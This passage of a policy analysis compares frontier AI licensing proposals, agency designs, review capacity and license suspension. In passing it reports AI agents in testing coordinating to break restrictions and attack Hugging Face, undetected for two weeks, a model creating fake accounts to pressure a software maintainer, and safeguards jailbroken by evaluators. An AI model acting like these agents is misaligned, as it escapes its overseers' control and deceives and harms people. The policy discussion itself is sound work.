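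The most encouraging evidence comes from tests built on past failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents with it, then turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in real use. A licensing authority could collect such tests from every developer and require each applicant to pass them. The authority would have to keep some tests secret, or developers would train their models on the answers.

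But somebody has to discover each failure first, which often takes longer than a review before release. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company, and the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses this to argue for staged release and repeated authorization. Under that approach, the purchasing agent would get a limited license after passing the tests, perhaps for a thousand retailers with a low spending cap. If each retailer ran 300 jobs, that would provide the 300,000 trials needed for the limit of 1 in 100,000, under real conditions and at some risk to real suppliers.

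## Approval, veto and deadline rules in recent proposals

A statute's decision rule sets who must act, what they must show, and what happens if nobody acts in time. It can determine whether an agent is sold even when the test evidence is the same. Suppose an agent completes 100 varied test scenarios without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to almost 3%. If the legal limit is 1%, the agent stays off the market when the developer must prove that it meets the limit, but goes on sale when the government must prove that it exceeds the limit.

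The Food and Drug Administration has different rules for testing a new drug on people and for selling it. To test the drug, a company files an application and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. To sell it, the company must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes. Both rules start from a prohibition, but if the agency does not respond, the company may begin testing after 30 days and still may not sell the drug. Only the rule for sales is a license in the strict sense, because it requires the authority to agree.

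### The proposals side by side

After their 2023 framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans eight days apart. OpenAI's plan is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology reproduced and annotated under the same title. Anthropic summarized its plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

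Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now H.R. 10538, in September. By then, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a bill that would grant blocking power. Trump's June executive order is the rule in force.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | If the authority does nothing | Ground for refusal | Appeal | Penalty |
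|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A finding based on classified cyber tests | Before other trusted partners get access | The developer goes ahead | None | None | None |
| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | 10^26 FLOP | Release | Release is legal if the developer is taking part in tests | Failure to take part or hand over material | None in the bill | At least $1 million a day |
| OpenAI's plan | The most capable models | Release | Release is legal after a deadline | None | Nothing to appeal | Consequences for breaking safety and reporting duties, with no amounts |
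| Anthropic's plan | 10^25 FLOP, plus a test of company size | Release | Release is legal | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | Safeguards against misuse of the power | Civil fines tied to global revenue |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | The most advanced capabilities | Release | Release is legal | The government judges the model unsafe | Federal court | Not public |
| H.R. 10538 (Sanders-Casar) | 10^25 FLOP, which the department can change | Development and release | The activity stays illegal | The new department's rules, and a ban on superintelligence | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison |

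Of these proposals, only the Sanders-Casar bill contains a license in the strict sense, though Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also requires approval before release. In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act as the only bill that requires such approval, but they counted only three bills they considered serious, which evidently did not include H.R. 10538.

Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (July 2026) that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill relies on audits, and an audit requirement alone doesn't let officials approve or refuse a release. Bad findings may embarrass a developer or expose it to penalties, but they don't make the release illegal.

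### Tests that nobody has to pass

S. 2938 would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing program and hands over whatever the secretary of energy requests, which can include the code, training data and weights. The program would give the developer a formal report on the system's risks and recommend ways to contain them. Nextgov's headline called the bill an approval framework, but the bill sets no standard that a system must meet and does not require an official to approve the release. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore release the system the day after receiving the report, even if the findings were alarming.

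Slow testing might still hold up a release, because the bill does not specify when a developer has finished taking part. The department could argue that participation lasts until the tests end, while the developer could argue that it complied by handing over the weights. The prohibition also has no start or end date of its own, although the department has 90 days to set up the program and the program expires after seven years unless Congress renews it. Read literally, the prohibition would ban releases before the program exists and after it expires. Congress could fix both problems by changing a few lines of the bill.

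The bill's sponsors seem to have intended it mainly to gather evidence. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Licensing itself would need a second act of Congress. The secretary would also need Congress's approval to change the definition of an advanced system, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

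The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would hurt small companies much more than large ones. Thirty days of illegal release would cost at least $30 million, which is 6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.06% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might reasonably treat the minimum as a fee. Courts could impose larger fines, since the bill sets no maximum, but Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to global revenue and raise them for repeat violations addresses the problem more directly.

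### When the evaluator misses the deadline

OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

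Khan objects that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because models ship if CAISI is too overloaded to evaluate them in time. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. Suppose three labs submit models in the same week, and CAISI can evaluate only one at a time, taking 30 days for each. With a 45-day deadline, CAISI would be halfway through the second model when the second and third became free to ship. Under a license, the third model would wait until day 90. A single 45-day extension would give CAISI time to finish all three, and no developer would wait longer than under a license. Such clusters are realistic, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale within the same month.

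A missed deadline in OpenAI's plan would do less harm than Khan's criticism might suggest. CAISI cannot stop a release even when it finishes on time, so the public would lose only the findings and the pressure they would put on the developer. In a plan with blocking power, a missed deadline would do much more damage, because the government would lose its chance to block the model before release. OpenAI's omission of that power therefore matters more than its choice of deadline. Khan concedes that OpenAI left it out for a respectable reason, to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. She also points out that OpenAI would preserve liability for severe harm, but that a lawsuit would not undo a catastrophe.

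Any deadline creates an incentive to delay. If an application is approved automatically when the agency misses the deadline, a developer gains by sending incomplete records and answering questions slowly. Congress could start the clock only when the application is complete and stop it while the developer owes an answer. A hostile or cautious official could then keep finding the application incomplete, so the statute would also have to list what a complete application contains. If a missed deadline means refusal, officials are tempted to delay, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will rarely hear about a useful one they held up.

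### Powers to block

Anthropic's plan would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic lists four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape their developers' control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test for these dangers, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them.

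Khan describes the plan as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison is too generous on approval, because an airline may not fly a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it, whereas under Anthropic's plan a model can go on sale unless officials act. Anthropic also writes throughout of power to "block or deter" a deployment, and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. A government that adopted only the power to deter could fine a company for releasing a dangerous model but could not stop the release, and a fine would come too late for the catastrophes Anthropic lists.

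The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks had produced no public text by mid-September. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and that they could challenge a block in federal court. The extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts who would verify and test the models.

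The negotiators would also have to decide what happens to the model while the case is in court. If it stays off the market, a mistaken block could last for most of the model's commercial life, and the model would be obsolete by the time the company won. If the company may release it in the meantime, the block offers little protection, and none if the model's weights are published, because they cannot be recalled. Congress could keep the block in force but require a court to rule within a few weeks. The court would then have to judge technical evidence quickly, but this is a smaller problem than the other two.

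### A ban, a pause and a license in one bill

The Sanders-Casar bill combines three rules that people often discuss as one. It permanently bans artificial superintelligence, so nobody could apply to build it. It also pauses work on advanced AI and sets up a license after the pause.

Sanders and Casar appear to have narrowed their proposed ban before introducing the bill. Their early September document, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They announced their plans on September 3, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His statement could have supported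 an argument that the ban covered a product already on sale.

The text they introduced on September 23 sets a higher threshold, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system must either beat people in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This threshold is better, but regulators would still need a list of tasks to define "most". They also could not test the second ability by having a system attempt it.

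Casar highlighted a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Stan, however, reports that the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The two readings lead to very different laws. In July, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, so it can deceive people. If that capacity alone made a system illegal, the new department could license few frontier models.

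The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. It has no fixed end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, so a company could wait a long time if courts read the staffing condition strictly. A president who left the department empty out of dislike for the law would also prolong the pause.

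Stan reports that after the pause, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The charter is a developer license, and the final approval is a model license. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department would have complete access to a lab's digital and physical infrastructure, and that its secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed.

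The penalties are far heavier than those in the other proposals. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors' September summary also includes a "corporate death penalty". Prison deters wealthy executives in a way that fines do not, but it makes vague definitions more dangerous, because an engineer should be able to tell before starting a training run whether it is a crime.

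### What a decision at release misses

Four of the six rules in the table, and the voluntary review under Trump's order, take effect at or shortly before release. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a lab could let a model write the code for its successor without deploying the model.

Blocking a model's sale would not stop automated AI research, which is one of the dangers on Anthropic's own list. If that research is hazardous, the hazard arises inside the lab, while the model is doing the research. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The government would then know that such work was under way, but the company would not need permission for it.

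The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of the timing question, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the attack as a reason for the bill. It says over 1,000 agents coordinated to break their restrictions, which is closer to METR's count of agents on the message board than to its count of attackers. It quotes several messages, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

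S. 2938 would not have prohibited anything OpenAI did. Its definition of deployment requires an action by the developer, and OpenAI never chose to give the agents outside access. The Department of Energy might have been testing the same model at the time and recommended better containment, but OpenAI could have declined the advice.

A power to block releases would not have applied either, because there was no release. The security rules in Anthropic's plan come closer to covering the test. They would require developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from inside the company as well as outside. If "threats" includes the company's own agents, those rules would have applied. The duty of care in the Senate talks might have applied too, depending on whether it covers how a company tests a product or only how it designs one.

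OpenAI's plan, published the month before, would require companies to report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", but these models were not deployed. Its periodic outside assessments would fill part of this gap, since they would cover highly capable internal deployments and the lab's internal monitoring. An assessor might have noticed that nobody was watching the agents closely enough, but an annual visit in March might have missed this.

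The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill might have prevented the incident by stopping the work altogether. It is less certain that the license that follows the pause would have prevented it. OpenAI would have submitted a plan before development, and the plan would presumably have described the test environment as isolated, because the company thought it was. An official who approved the plan without inspecting the lab's systems would have approved that mistake too. The department would have had access to those systems, and using it would have been more useful than approving the plan.

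A House bill unveiled on July 23 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This power can shorten an incident only after someone has noticed it, which reportedly took almost two weeks in the July incident.

### Permission to train, test and release

Moving the licensing decision from release to the start of training would cover everything that happens in the lab, but the authority would have to decide using only the developer's forecast of what the model could do. A mistaken refusal would also lose more than one at release, because nobody would learn what the model could have done.

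The July incident suggests a way around part of this difficulty. An inspector can check whether a model's test environment is connected to the internet, whether someone reads the logs each day, and whether a person can shut the agents down, all without knowing how capable the model will be. A license to train could depend on those facts, and the decision about capabilities could wait until there is a model to test. A license that depends on test results can only come after testing, so the rules for testing have to come earlier.

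Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) comes closest to covering the period in between. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This goes well beyond Anthropic's June plan, which applied the power to block to deployment. The proposal is still not a license in the strict sense, because a training run could continue unless the government stepped in to stop it. The wait resembles the 30 days before a drug trial, in that the lab could presumably go ahead if nobody objected.

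Even the shorter wait is more than four times as long as OpenAI reportedly took to discover the July breach, so slow-moving problems would have time to surface. If labs could keep testing a model during the wait, it would not have prevented the attack, but evaluators inside the lab might have prevented it or noticed it sooner. The wait would also be a burden on labs, because METR's time horizon for the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, and 90 days is more than four-fifths of a doubling. A lab would have good reason to argue that its new model was only slightly stronger than the last, and could release five small improvements instead of one large one. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

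David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. The charge partly applies to the risk assessments and the resident evaluators, which a large lab can afford more easily than a new one. It applies less well to the wait before using a much stronger model, which burdens the leading lab most and gives everyone else two or three months to catch up. Still, a wait binding on every leading lab could benefit the incumbents by sparing them the expense of racing each other. The public would also benefit if the race is what makes them careless.

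For top-tier systems, the best arrangement would probably use different defaults at different stages. Training would need a license based on containment and security, which an agency can check in advance. Internal use of a much stronger model could begin after a fixed wait unless the government objected, because evaluators would already be on site and a delay would deprive the lab of its main research tool. The first public release would need affirmative approval, with a deadline and one extension. If the agency missed the extended deadline, the model would stay off the market, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision. Minor updates could ship if the agency did not respond. This arrangement would cost more than any of the company plans, and it depends on an agency that can finish most of its work on time.

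### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the bills has become law, and the present Congress ends in early January. As of March 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 had recorded no action on S. 2938 since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill's testing program may still become law through a broader bill, which Sen. Blackburn's office says would set up a program of the same name in the same department, along with rules on matters such as AI chatbots and children's safety online.

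Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The November elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins describes an incoming Democratic majority in which Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day one". It is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will agree. Even some AI safety campaigners have reservations, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

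The strongest objection to the pause is that other countries might not pause too. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the pause would begin before anyone had signed it. If foreign labs kept working, the United States would lose part of its lead and the world would still get the dangerous systems. A license with deadlines would sacrifice less of that lead, so it is easier to defend while there is no treaty.

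President Trump has made the same argument more bluntly. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In his June order, he had already declined to authorize any mandatory license. He can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. He would probably be more likely to sign a bill with blocking power and a right to sue, which Senate negotiators were considering before the election, than one that requires approval for every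 release.

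## What kind of agency would decide

Congress could give licensing decisions to a new commission, a cabinet department, an office inside an existing department, or private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. All four could use the same test results, but they differ in how easily a president, a company or an appropriations committee could influence the decision.

| Design | Who appoints and removes its heads | Expertise | Money | How it could be captured | How it could be starved |
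|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commission | The president appoints several members with the Senate's consent, and can now fire any of them | New staff | Annual appropriations, or fees if Congress allows them | Members and staff hope for jobs in the industry | Seats stay empty until the commission lacks a quorum |
| Cabinet department | The president appoints one secretary with the Senate's consent, and can fire that person | New staff, plus any offices Congress moves in | Annual appropriations | The secretary follows instructions from the White House, or is close to the companies | A president who dislikes the law leaves posts unfilled |
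| Office in an existing department | Usually the department's secretary, who answers to the president | The department's scientists and laboratories | A share of the department's budget | The department also has a duty to promote the industry | The department moves staff and money elsewhere |
| Licensed private evaluators | Their own boards or owners, though the government can withdraw the license | Specialists on private salaries | Fees from AI companies | Companies take their business to the most lenient evaluator | The government has too few inspectors to check the evaluators |

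### Two commissions designed for digital platforms

Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act, introduced in 2022 and revised in 2023, would create a commission to write rules for large online platforms. The revised bill would also cover services whose content comes mainly from algorithms, such as chatbots. A council of technologists, public-interest experts and industry representatives would propose technical standards. The commission could investigate and fine companies, but developers would not need its approval to release a model.

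The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced in July 2023, would require the largest platforms to hold a license, which the commission could revoke if a company repeatedly broke the law. The requirement depends on a company's size and number of users, so a small lab with a dangerous model would not need a license. A licensed platform could also release a model without any test.

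Both commissions would have five members, with no more than three from one party. The FTC has long had a similar structure. Its members served seven-year terms, and the president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The independent oversight body in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would presumably have needed similar protection.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

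In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that the FTC's protection against removal is unconstitutional. The decision overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that supported independent commissions.

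Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing for penalties. An AI licensing commission would do all three, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will.

One of the two openings the Court left is for the Federal Reserve, which may have a special position because it follows the tradition of the early national banks. An AI agency has no comparable predecessor from the 1790s. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that, on the same day, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case when Trump fired her for cause.

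The Supreme Court contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. A body that tested models and reported to Congress, but could not approve or refuse anything, might therefore keep legal protections that stop the president from firing its head for publishing findings. The president could still ignore those findings. No court has ruled on such a body for AI, and forcing a lab to hand over a model might itself count as executive power.

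Congress might still pass a licensing law that tries to make the agency independent by limiting the president's power to fire commissioners. In earlier cases the Court struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force, so the agency would keep its powers but lose its independence. Congress could make the licensing powers lapse if the Court strikes down the limit. But a president who opposed licensing could then end it by firing one commissioner and winning the lawsuit.

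A commission still makes a strange decision easier to notice than a single head does, because its members vote and can publish dissents. But a president has the most reason to fire the members most likely to dissent, and a five-member vote takes longer. The case for a new commission is much weaker after *Slaughter* than it was in 2023.

### A department or a single administrator

The Sanders-Casar bill would put its new Department of Artificial Intelligence under one secretary. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, proposed a smaller agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator with the Senate's consent. Unlike either digital commission, this agency would judge the AI systems themselves, sorting them by how much concern they raise and requiring permits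 for the more worrying ones. It would also have emergency powers.

If one person heads the agency, the public knows whom to blame, which was also Roberts's argument for presidential control. A cabinet secretary can also defend the agency's budget in person. However, a company or a White House aide who wants to influence a decision has only one person to persuade.

A new agency devoted to AI would also be unusually vulnerable to influence from the industry it regulates. Few American companies are at the frontier, so an examiner who wanted a better-paid job in the same field would probably have to seek it from a license applicant. Congress could require a waiting period before examiners join a lab, but a long one would deter some of the best recruits.

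### An office in Commerce or Energy

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks that would have required developers of the largest models to get a license before release. License tiers would have determined how widely they could share a model. The senators left the choice of agency open, listing the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body and a new agency as options. In a bill that December, they chose a review office in Commerce.

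The Department of Energy has national laboratories, supercomputers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons secrets, which is partly why S. 2938 would put its testing program there. Those laboratories are also research partners and customers of AI companies. The Department of Commerce already has CAISI, and what happened to it in 2026 is the best evidence of what can happen to a small technical office inside a large department.

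ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes how CAISI's director lost the job in April within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been filling in. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

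Control has been moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

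The AP also reports the opposing view, that a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration plans to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while the budget for NIST's laboratories falls. But the stated purpose of the increase includes "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An office with that goal has a reason to approve American models quickly. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

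### How many models an agency could review

The average number of models under review equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the length of a review in years. If 30 models a year each need 60 days:

30 × 60/365 ≈ 4.9

About five models would be under review at any time. Doubling either the number of models or the length of the review would raise that to about ten.

Suppose each review occupies ten specialists, two for each of the four dangers on Anthropic's list and two for the safety case. Five teams would need 50 specialists, who would be busy 99% of the time, so any cluster of releases would create a queue. If models arrived at random and never had to wait, more than five would be under review at once over a third of the time, and eight or more about an eighth of the time. Eight teams, or 80 specialists, would therefore be safer.

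CAISI probably has about 30 people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK AI Security Institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the British institute roughly 100 employees. If everyone at CAISI only reviewed models, it could form three teams and finish about 18 models a year. Twelve of the 30 models would remain unreviewed after the first year, and finishing them would take about eight more months.

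The budget is small too. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $10 million for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. Under its assumptions about overhead, contracts and computing, 80 specialists and ten support staff would cost about $41 million.

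That would pay only for reviews. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for its existing assignments, which include building new tests and tracking foreign AI but not licensing. Adding the review teams would bring the total to between $100 million and $125 million, depending on how much the work overlaps. Representative Obernolte has suggested a budget close to $100 million for CAISI even without licensing, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

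Applicants could pay for all of this. A fee of about $4.2 million for each of the 30 models would cover a budget of $125 million, and that is a small sum for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fees would protect the agency from a hostile appropriations committee, but its payroll would then depend on the companies it judges. Congress could reduce that problem by charging each large developer an annual fee that stays the same however many applications it submits and whether or not they are approved.

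Hiring may be harder than funding. The $195,200 salary is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and IFP says NIST would need special pay rules to compete with industry for senior researchers. Labs can also offer shares. Some specialists will accept less, however. The Star describes a computer scientist who joined the British institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The scientist's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

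AI agents could shorten reviews by running tests and reading transcripts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects them to multiply what small teams can do. If they cut a review to 30 days, CAISI's three teams could handle all 30 models. But the best agents come from the companies under review, so the agency would need to check that a lab's model was not overlooking faults in its successor.

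### Private evaluators under government license

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, would avoid federal pay scales by creating a market of private regulators, an idea they first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, since the government fixes the required level of safety.

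Their main example for frontier AI is the risk of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license the testing companies, initially on the general principle that their work "warrants high confidence" that attackers can't use a model to produce certain toxins. The group would keep checking the companies' methods and results, and would suspend or revoke the licenses of those that fell short. This scheme licenses the testing companies, and a developer would need a license too only if the statute made release illegal without the testing company's approval.

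Hadfield and Clark claim their system would let a government watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. This doesn't help much at the frontier, where there are only five to ten companies. Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition fails if an industry has two or three firms. If six labs, including Clark's employer, hired three evaluators, each evaluator would have two clients on average, and refusing a model could cost it half its income.

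Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to make losing a license worse for an evaluator than losing a client. That works best where failures are common enough to count, as with self-driving car accidents. An evaluator that was careless about biological weapons might have a perfect record for years, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor. The government would therefore have to retest some models itself.

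Retesting a sample of models would take far fewer people than reviewing every model. If officials picked six of the 30 models at random and spent 60 days on each, they would be reviewing about one at a time, which CAISI could manage with its present staff. If an evaluator wrongly passed one model a year, there would be only a one-in-five chance that officials would retest it, so the penalty would have to be severe.

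Hadfield and Clark draw their own warnings from cases in which the government delegated the work and then failed to check it. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were shielded from liability for their errors. They also judge that the FAA's oversight was grossly underfunded before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Congress could remove evaluators' incentive to please clients by having the agency assign an evaluator to each application and set the fee. This would give up most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but would keep the private-sector salaries and specialist skills. With only a handful of frontier labs to evaluate, that seems a good trade.

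### Licenses as rewards and punishments

A president could use any of these bodies to help friendly labs and hurt critical ones. Presidents already have some of this leverage, as the June export letter to Anthropic showed. Licensing would extend it to every covered release, and after *Slaughter* the president could fire any official who refused to cooperate.

Delay would be the easiest way for the agency to punish a lab without appearing to. Suppose two labs submit equally safe models. The agency approves the first on day 20. It sends the second lab four requests for more records and approves its model on day 120. The second lab has lost 100 days but has no refusal to challenge. Favoritism is even harder to detect, because a lab that gets an undeserved approval will not sue.

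Supporters of licensing can answer that a statute would restrain officials more than the informal requests and export letters of 2026 do. Under *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect the head of the agency from being fired, but it can still limit what that person may lawfully do. It could require the same tests and pass marks for every applicant, a deadline for each decision, and a public record of White House contacts about pending applications. The staff or the assigned evaluator would publish findings, with dangerous details removed, before the head decided, and the head would have to explain in writing any decision to overrule them. CAISI's silence since the summer shows why the law should require publication.

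These rules would make abuse more visible and easier to challenge in court, but a president willing to accept bad publicity could still do a lot of damage before a judge ruled. The danger is greater with a license than with blocking power, because an official can hurt a lab simply by not approving its model. This is a good reason to require approval only for the top tier, and to have an independent testing body report to Congress on the same models the executive agency is reviewing.

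## Suspending licenses and recalling released models

Suspending a license makes it illegal to keep selling or running a system for a time, and revoking the license makes the ban permanent. Recall is a technical measure that takes a released model out of use or replaces it with a corrected or earlier version. An authority can take legal action without a recall, or order a recall without legal action against the license. For example, it could forbid a lab to sign up new customers while existing ones keep using the model, or require the lab to return to last month's version without changing its license. A model could also keep running after its license is revoked because thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

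### Grounds, notice and hearings

A licensing statute would have to list the grounds for suspension. Some involve fault, such as lying in an application, breaking a condition or hiding an incident, but others do not. For example, the purchasing agent's limit was one break-in per 100,000 jobs, but the rate in real use might be one in 5,000 even though the applicant tested honestly. The authority would need to suspend that license too, but it would have little reason to stop the company from applying again.

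Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, already sets a default procedure. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance. A lab that repaired its login filter in that time could keep its license. The rule exempts willful violations and cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Safety would cover most of the emergencies that AI licensing is meant to address, and "interest" could cover much more. Congress could narrow the exception for AI by requiring the licensing authority to describe a specific danger in writing.

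An agency that skips the advance notice must still generally give the license holder a hearing soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a harness-racing trainer without a prior hearing after a horse failed a drug test, but held that he had a right to a prompt hearing afterwards. If Congress required a formal hearing, section 557 of the same title would forbid interested outsiders from lobbying the decision-makers in private and require officials to put any such contact on the public record. One appeals court applied that ban to the White House in 1993, though a president could now cite *Slaughter* to argue for an exemption.

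Under Section 558(c), a holder who applies for renewal on time also keeps the old license until the agency makes a final decision. An authority that issued one-year licenses could not remove such a holder's model by letting the year run out. A slow review would therefore leave a licensed model on the market, even though it would delay the release of a new one.

### Fines and the right to a jury

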